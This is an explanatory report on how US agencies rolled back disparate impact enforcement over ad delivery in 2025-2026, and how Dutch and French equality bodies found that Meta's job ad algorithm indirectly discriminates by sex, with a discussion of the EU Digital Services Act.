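HUD took the guidance out of use on September 17, 2025, and published the official notice in April 2026. The notice, *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents*, lists eight withdrawn documents, on subjects from assistance animals to criminal records. HUD withdrew guidance if no statute called for it, if it didn't match the law, or if it didn't reduce compliance burdens. HUD argued that agencies sometimes use non-binding guidance to bind companies without the public procedure that a regulation requires. That concern is fair, because a company that HUD can investigate has good reason to treat HUD's advice as a rule.

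HUD did not say which test the ad guidance had failed or dispute its account of how ad delivery works, so the withdrawal is not a finding that skewed delivery is lawful. HUD said it could still act against anything that violates the text of the Act, and that people could still sue within two years.

HUD had also changed which cases it would pursue. In a memo of September 16, 2025, it prioritized cases with clear evidence of intentional discrimination and called earlier enforcement "ideological", according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. A skewed ad audience is seldom clear evidence of intent on its own.

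### The dispute over disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to give enforcement of such liability low priority and to review the regulations that provide for it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) adds that the administration would reassess investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments that rely on disparate impact.

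The administration mainly argues that civil rights law should protect individuals and guarantee equal opportunity, not equal outcomes. In its view, disparate impact creates a presumption of discrimination that is almost impossible to rebut whenever groups fare differently. In August 2026, HUD added that a company may not know about a disparity until it pays for an analysis, and that it then has a reason to remove the disparity by using race, a practice the law otherwise forbids. HUD also said that the racial categories in such analyses are often arbitrary.

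Civil rights groups reply that the theory has only ever covered practices that have a discriminatory effect and no legitimate business justification, as Rouzer (2026) explains in the National Consumer Law Center's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The center's Odette Williamson says that credit discrimination persists, sometimes "in new and disguised ways", in products that use AI. In *Trump’s Executive Order*, the Leadership Conference also objects that the order pushes agencies to ask courts to lift consent decrees already won under the theory.

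The administration overstates the presumption. Under the test HUD described in 2024, the plaintiff must first prove that a practice causes the effect, and the defendant can then justify it. The worry about racial balancing has a better basis, because Meta's VRS adjusts bids to meet a racial benchmark. That benchmark is not a fixed quota, and the system partly corrects steering by Meta's own software, but a court hostile to any use of race might not accept those distinctions.

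### What changed in housing and credit rules

In January 2026 HUD proposed deleting its disparate impact regulation. It noted that courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute after a 2024 Supreme Court decision, and argued that courts should decide questions of disparate impact themselves. HUD said the deletion would not affect anyone's rights. In August it proposed similar changes to its rules for recipients of HUD money and opened a 60-day comment period. Ad platforms would not ordinarily receive HUD money.

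The January proposal would keep HUD's rule on the choice of media and locations for housing ads, which the Justice Department had used against Meta. But it would delete a sentence that allows plaintiffs to prove violations of HUD's housing rules from discriminatory effects. Plaintiffs who relied on effects would then have to base that argument on the statute and the Supreme Court's 2015 decision.

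The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has gone further on credit. According to Venable, the bureau told Congress in spring 2026 that it had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement. Its final rule took effect in July. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the bureau argues that the credit statute has no wording about effects and that the old rule relied solely on legislative history. Opponents can cite the same history, in which a 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies could "look at the effects of a creditor's practices".

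For ads, the change to the rule on discouraging applicants may matter more. The credit statute protects "applicants", and someone who never saw a loan ad has usually not applied. Regulators added the rule in 1975 to cover discrimination "occurring before an application is initiated". Rouzer notes that the rule had stopped lenders from choosing not to market to Black communities. Ads that merely encourage people in white neighborhoods to apply now fall outside it. The Fair Housing Act, which the CFPB can't change, also covers home loans.

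The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued over the credit rule in May 2026. The alliance's president, Lisa Rice, said in a statement that "the statute did not change". The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Consumer Finance Monitor reported that written arguments would run until January 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts development group filed a second suit on October 29.

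| Field | Basis for disparate impact claims | Federal change since 2025 | What agencies cannot remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | Supreme Court decision of 2015 | HUD withdrew its ad guidance and proposed deleting its regulation | The statute and the 2015 decision |
| Jobs, by race or sex | Supreme Court decision of 1971 and a 1991 statute | Low enforcement priority | The statute |
| Jobs, by age | Supreme Court decision of 2005 | Low enforcement priority | The statute, with its weaker test |
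| Credit | The CFPB's old rule; the Supreme Court has not decided | The new rule rejects such claims | The statute's ban on intentional discrimination |

### Which claims about ads survive

The new policy doesn't protect an employer that excludes women from the audience for a job ad, because that is intentional discrimination. It also doesn't protect a platform whose software uses a person's sex or race to decide who sees an ad. In 2022, the Justice Department accused Meta of doing this, and in California, Samantha Liapes has made a similar claim about age and gender.

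Claims about proxies are less certain. HUD's 2024 guidance treated the use of a proxy as possible intentional discrimination. This makes sense if a platform uses diaper purchases to avoid showing ads to parents. Intent is harder to argue when a model weighs thousands of behaviors that together correlate with race, and nobody chose any of them for that reason.

If women miss a job ad only because retailers bid more to reach them, the platform has not used anyone's sex, and a discrimination claim depends almost entirely on disparate impact. The same is true if the platform chooses who sees the ad using predictions based only on behavior, unless a court accepts that behavior as a proxy for sex. Most audits measure who saw an ad and can't distinguish these cases from deliberate use of sex or race. Even the 2019 audit that used transparent images showed only that Facebook's software had skewed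 delivery, not whether it had used anyone's sex to do so.

The Fair Housing Act's ban on ads that indicate a preference requires no proof of intent or disparate impact, but it may not cover a neutral ad shown mostly to white people.

Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims in housing and employment. But the loss of federal enforcement matters more for ads than for most kinds of discrimination, because people rarely know which ads they were not shown. HUD can act without a victim coming forward, and the Justice Department could buy its own test ads.

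State law can fill part of this gap. Washington's attorney general forced Facebook to change its ad targeting in 2018, and the pending case over college ads relies on District of Columbia law. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general pledged to keep enforcing federal and state civil rights law in housing, lending, employment and other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Their statement could support cases over ads but does not create a new limit on ad delivery. According to the National Association of Realtors, Trump's order also told the US attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state laws in this area.

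### The end date for oversight of Meta

Under the Justice Department's settlement with Meta, court oversight of the company was due to end on June 27, 2026. The review of consent judgments that Trump ordered in 2025 could also cover the settlement, because the department's lawsuit had alleged disparate impact. But the lawsuit had also alleged intentional discrimination, so rejecting disparate impact would have removed only part of its basis.

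Unless the parties or the court extended the settlement, Meta's duty to meet the coverage targets ended on that date, as did Guidehouse's reviews and the department's right to object to new targeting options for housing ads. Meta could then keep the VRS for housing ads voluntarily, as it had already chosen to do for job and credit ads, or relax it. The end date alone therefore doesn't establish whether the system still runs for any of the three ad types.

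Outsiders could test whether Meta still adjusts the delivery of housing ads by repeating the experiment in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. If ads declared as housing still reached a different racial mix from undeclared ads, as they did in 2025, Meta would probably still be making the adjustment. If the difference had disappeared, Meta might have turned the system off or changed ordinary delivery so that it needed less correction.

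## European rulings on Facebook job ads

In 2025, as US agencies moved away from disparate impact, equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found that Facebook's delivery of job ads indirectly discriminates by sex. Indirect discrimination is the European counterpart of disparate impact. The evidence came from campaigners who bought a small number of job ads and read the delivery reports that Facebook gives every advertiser.

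### Job ads with no targeting

The first of these European tests, AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination*, dates from 2020. The Berlin nonprofit advertised jobs for machine learning developers, truck drivers, hairdressers, child care workers, legal counsels and nurses on Facebook and Google. The ads ran in Germany, Poland, France, Spain and Switzerland and linked to real vacancies on the job site Indeed. AlgorithmWatch targeted the ads only by geographical area, which the platforms require.

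In Germany, Facebook showed the truck driver ad to 4,864 men and 386 women (93% men). It showed the child care ad, which ran at the same time, to 258 men and 6,456 women (4% men). A two-proportion test gives a Z of about 97, so chance can't explain the gap. Grammatical gender can't explain it either, because every ad used the masculine form of the job title.

Each ad also showed a picture related to the job. To find out how much the picture mattered, AlgorithmWatch ran several versions of a truck driver ad in France. One used a form of "driver" that covers both sexes and another used only the feminine *chauffeuse*. Two more replaced the picture of a truck, one with a country road and the other with cosmetics. Facebook relied mostly on the pictures to decide who saw the ad, which agrees with what Ali and colleagues found in 2019.

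On Google, the ad shown most to men and the ad shown most to women never differed by more than 20 percentage points in gender split. The pattern was also inconsistent. In Germany, the truck driver ad reached the largest share of women. AlgorithmWatch had to set a maximum price per click on Google, whereas Facebook chose its own bids within the budget, so the test can't show that Google's system is fairer. The Facebook data also had gaps because Facebook suspended all the Spanish ads after a few hours, calling them a "get rich quick scheme", and suspended two Polish ads as political.

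Global Witness, a British campaign group, ran a similar test in Britain in 2021 and later repeated it in other countries. The table gives the published results for individual ads.

| Test | Job | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch, Germany, 2020 | Truck driver | 93% men |
| AlgorithmWatch, Germany, 2020 | Child care worker | 96% women |
| Global Witness, Britain, 2021 | Mechanic | 96% men |
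| Global Witness, Britain, 2021 | Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| Global Witness, Britain, 2021 | Pilot | 75% men |
| Global Witness, Britain, 2021 | Psychologist | 77% women |
| Global Witness, Netherlands, 2023 | Mechanic | 96% men |
| Global Witness, Netherlands, 2023 | Receptionist | 97% women |
| Global Witness, France, 2023 | Pilot | 85% men |
| Global Witness, France, 2023 | Early childhood worker | 94% women |

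The Dutch figures come from *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, a notice by Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that brought the Dutch case. The French and Dutch ads ran for two days at a time between February and April 2023, according to a CNN report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. They advertised real vacancies from Indeed, this time with gender-neutral wording and pictures. The skew therefore didn't depend on a photograph of a truck, though Facebook's software could still identify the job from the text.

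Campaigners quote their most striking results. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* gives pooled figures for several countries, in which the audience was 90.9% men for ads for stereotypically male jobs and 78.6% women for ads for typically female ones. HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* gives the first figure, rounded to 91%, for mechanic ads alone in six countries. The pooled figures are still lopsided, but the second is well below the 94% to 97% that Global Witness reported for nursery nurses, receptionists and early childhood workers.

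Like the 2019 US experiment, the AlgorithmWatch and Global Witness tests compared jobs that need different qualifications. Far more men than women hold a pilot's license, so a mostly male audience for a pilot ad may partly reflect who could apply. Imana and colleagues designed their US audit to avoid this problem by pairing jobs with similar qualifications. The AlgorithmWatch and Global Witness tests also can't separate the effect of predicted clicks from that of rival bids.

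### Complaints in three countries

Global Witness took its British results to the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law in Great Britain, and to the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. It also complained about ad targeting, because Facebook had approved test ads that excluded women or people over 55 after asking the advertiser only to confirm that it complied with Facebook's non-discrimination policy. Global Witness withdrew those ads before anyone saw them.

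In April 2019, Facebook's public ad library showed that only 3% of the people who had seen one of the company's own British recruitment ads were 55 or older, although nearly 20% of its British users were. Global Witness could not tell from this whether Facebook had targeted younger people or its software had selected them.

The company replied that its system tries to show people the ads "they will be most interested in" and that it was reviewing the findings. It was also considering whether to extend its US and Canadian limits on targeting for job, housing and credit ads to other regions. It later did so in the European Union, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 interview with a lawyer for one of the Dutch complainants. Those limits could not have changed the results of tests in which the advertiser had not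 targeted anyone by sex.

In 2023 Global Witness and its partners filed four more complaints, with the equality body and the data protection authority in both the Netherlands and France. The Dutch partner was Bureau Clara Wichmann, a women's rights organization. The French partners were Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, an association of women engineers. Ekklesia reported that the campaigners wanted the data protection authorities to check whether Facebook processed personal data transparently, legally and fairly. Only the two equality bodies appear to have published decisions.

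### How a small test becomes a legal presumption

EU law on sex discrimination at work comes mainly from a 2006 directive, which member states had to write into their own laws. Training slides by Luetz (2026) on discrimination by AI list three of the directive's articles, which define discrimination, prohibit it and assign the burden of proof.

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of one sex at a particular disadvantage compared with the other, even if no one intends it. The practice is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary.

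The complainant must first establish facts that support a presumption of discrimination. The burden of proof then shifts to the other side, which must prove that there was no discrimination, either by showing that the facts have an innocent explanation or by justifying the practice. In French hiring cases, a job applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must show that it had objective reasons for its decision (Défenseur des droits, 2018).

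This rule suits black-box audits well. In France, one ad reached an audience that was 94% women and another reached an audience that was 15% women, though the advertiser hadn't asked for either result. These figures suggest that the platform sorts people by sex, but they don't show how. Only the platform has the bids, predictions and user data that could explain the difference, so it has to produce that evidence, and it loses the case if it gives no answer or an incomplete one.

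Meta could argue that showing people ads that interest them is a legitimate aim. It would find it harder to show that this aim requires a heavily skewed audience. In the United States, Meta had already built the VRS to reduce such skews, although its 2022 settlement required the system only for housing ads. A complainant could cite the VRS as evidence that a less discriminatory method exists.

Like European law, US disparate impact law makes the defendant justify a practice, but a US plaintiff must first prove that the practice causes a disparity, whereas a European complainant needs only enough evidence to raise a presumption of discrimination. European complainants also avoid the US standing rules and the question of whether Facebook counts as an employment agency, both of which are obstacles to US lawsuits over job ads. The complainants in the Netherlands and France were organizations,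 and they did not need to find a woman who had missed a particular job.

In 2020, AlgorithmWatch wrote that victims might be unable to prove this kind of discrimination, because the law put the burden of proof on them and they could not know which jobs Facebook had hidden. The law already allowed the burden to shift at the time, but a truck driver looking for work would still have struggled to collect the initial facts. Global Witness overcame that problem by acting as an advertiser.

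### The Dutch decision

On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which judges complaints under Dutch equality law, ruled against Meta Platforms Ireland, the subsidiary that runs Facebook's ads in Europe. The complainants had asked whether Meta's algorithm indirectly discriminated by sex or age when it showed job ads to Dutch users.

The Institute held that equality law applied to Meta even though Meta was not the one hiring, because offering job ads on Facebook is a service and service providers may not discriminate by sex, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Five months later, a Washington, D.C., judge used similar reasoning when she let the case over college ads proceed against Meta.

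The Institute then accepted that Global Witness's research established a presumption of indirect discrimination. It reasoned that an algorithm that learns from clicks can build a biased picture of its users and reinforce stereotypes if nobody monitors it. Meta acknowledged that gender data could be part of the algorithm but, according to MediaLaws, did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping. The Institute ruled that Meta had failed to rebut the presumption.

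The Institute also found that Meta has a duty of care to investigate how far its ad algorithm relies on stereotypes and to take measures to neutralize the effect. Meta had not shown that it had done so. This goes further than a finding about a few ads because it requires Meta to look for skew itself rather than wait for outsiders to find it. However, the duty is vague because the Institute did not state how close to equal an audience has to be, whereas the US settlement contains a formula and numerical targets.

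The Institute did not uphold the complainants' claim of age discrimination. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, told Anadolu Ajansı that the tests had shown differences between age groups.

Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Bannor, a lawyer for the winning side, said Meta had admitted at the hearing that its algorithm uses gender, along with age, interests and location, to decide who sees which ads. MediaLaws describes a more cautious admission, that gender data can be part of the algorithm.

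The Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens in Dutch) called the discrimination indirect, but it may have been direct. The Institute's own guide for employers explains that an algorithm discriminates directly if it selects people by a protected trait such as sex, which is almost never allowed, and indirectly if it uses a seemingly neutral criterion. If Meta's model uses a person's sex to predict clicks, the discrimination may be direct, and Meta would lose most of its chance to justify the practice. But the complainants had asked about indirect discrimination, which they could establish from results alone. To show direct discrimination, they would have needed to know more about how the model used the data.

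The admission could also matter in the United States. In California, Samantha Liapes has to prove that Facebook's delivery algorithm uses age and gender directly. A statement about the European system would not prove that the American one works the same way, but it gives her lawyers a reason to ask whether it does.

### The French decision

The French equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025. It is an independent authority that handles complaints about discrimination and public services. Its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) summarizes the decision without naming the platform.

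The Défenseur relied on the test results for the pilot and early childhood ads and on studies showing that algorithms can automate discrimination. It concluded that the results created a presumption of indirect discrimination by sex. Men and women were each less likely to see ads for jobs mostly held by the other sex. Both lost opportunities, but women could suffer additional harm if the jobs they missed paid better.

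The French rights watchdog recommended that Meta take the measures needed to ensure that its job ads do not discriminate. According to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*, Meta had three months to report what it had done. A company spokesperson answered, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options."

The French complainants said this appeared to be the first time a European regulator had found that a social media platform's algorithm discriminates by gender. The Dutch ruling had come almost eight months earlier, so the claim holds only if the Dutch Institute doesn't count as a regulator.

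The Défenseur can investigate further than it seems to have done here. It has the power to obtain information from private companies. In another 2025 case, it brought in researchers to analyze the algorithms of a French platform that pays people for small online tasks. A similar inquiry at Meta might have shown whether the skew came from predicted clicks, prices or the direct use of users' sex.

### Neither decision binds Meta

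The Institute gives opinions, which a Dutch court would take into account but could reject, and it can't fine a company that ignores them. KVIA, an American broadcaster that carried CNN's report, overstated the effect of the Dutch ruling when it wrote that Facebook "must revise its advertising algorithm."

Organizations still take measures after more than three-quarters of the Institute's findings of discrimination, according to a September 2025 government letter published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025). This rate is a poor guide to what Meta will do, because a company that denies the Institute's jurisdiction is less likely to comply than one that accepts it, and changing an ad auction costs more than rewording a vacancy.

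The Défenseur's decisions are not binding either, but if a company ignores a recommendation, the Défenseur can issue a formal demand with a deadline. If the company ignores that too, the Défenseur can name it in a special report published in the government's official journal. The report can damage the company's reputation but does not force it to change its algorithm.

The French deadline passed in January 2026. The Défenseur's summary of the case, published that April, mentions no reply from Meta, and Bannor described no change to ad delivery in October. There is no public sign that the Défenseur has issued a formal demand or that the Dutch complainants have gone to court, where a judge could issue an order binding Meta.

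More than five years after Global Witness filed its British complaints, neither regulator appears to have announced a finding. Britain's Equality Act also has a shifting burden of proof, so the lack of a ruling doesn't mean that British law is less favorable to such a claim.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union also regulates ads through the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024. Its strictest rules cover platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook and YouTube. The European Commission enforces those rules and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which gives the Commission far more power over Meta than either equality body has.

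EU law bars platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses the special categories of data in EU data protection law. These are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data that identify a person, health, sex life and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, though a separate rule bans showing minors ads based on profiling. Meta can therefore use an adult's sex to choose job ads without breaking the profiling rule, even if doing so breaks equality law.

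The DSA's profiling rule could apply to racial skew, which none of the European tests measured. The EU's highest court held in 2022 that data can count as sensitive even if they reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly. It is less clear whether this covers a model that combines thousands of ordinary behaviors, none of which reveals a person's ethnicity by itself. The rule might also hinder a remedy. Meta's US system relies on estimates of users' race to detect and correct skew, and a European version would have to do so without the kind of profiling the DSA forbids. The rule creates no such obstacle to correcting skew by sex.

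The largest platforms must also keep a public library of their ads. Each entry must include the ad, who paid for it, when it ran, how many people it reached and the main targeting criteria, including any used to exclude people. An outsider can therefore catch an employer who excludes women. The DSA does not require figures on the sex of the people reached, but Meta's library includes them for ads shown in the EU. Researchers could use these figures to screen thousands of real job ads for skew without buying any ads, but not to explain what caused the skew.

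The duty to assess risks comes closest to covering the Dutch and French findings. Each year the largest platforms must assess how their services, including their systems for selecting ads, could harm fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. They must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, and an independent auditor checks their compliance. This duty covers sex and age as well as race. But the platform does the assessment itself, and the law sets no limit on skew, so a company could describe the problem, make a small adjustment and argue that it had complied.

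Outside researchers can test such an argument with access to internal data. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have been able to request non-public data from the largest platforms to study these risks. For ad delivery, they could ask for the make-up of the audience an ad could have reached, the predictions for men and women, and the bids the ad lost. They could then separate causes that they cannot separate with black-box audits. Platforms can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. No study of job ads based on this access appears to have been published yet.

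The Commission has used the DSA against Meta, but not over discriminatory ad delivery. Meta settled one case in November 2026 by making it easier for users to report illegal content (Stanciuc, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, 2026). On December 3, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta handles scam ads on Facebook and Instagram unlawfully, and it could impose a large fine (Jamaica Gleaner, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026). The investigation behind this finding began in 2024 and concerns which ads Meta accepts, not how it divides lawful ads between men and women.

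Private groups can also rely on the DSA in national courts. In October 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Dutch court ruled against Meta in a dispute over its practice of offering a chronological feed without profiling but repeatedly returning users to the personalized one. Bureau Clara Wichmann could bring a similar case about job ads, but it would probably also have to rely on Dutch equality law, because the DSA doesn't directly forbid unequal ad delivery.
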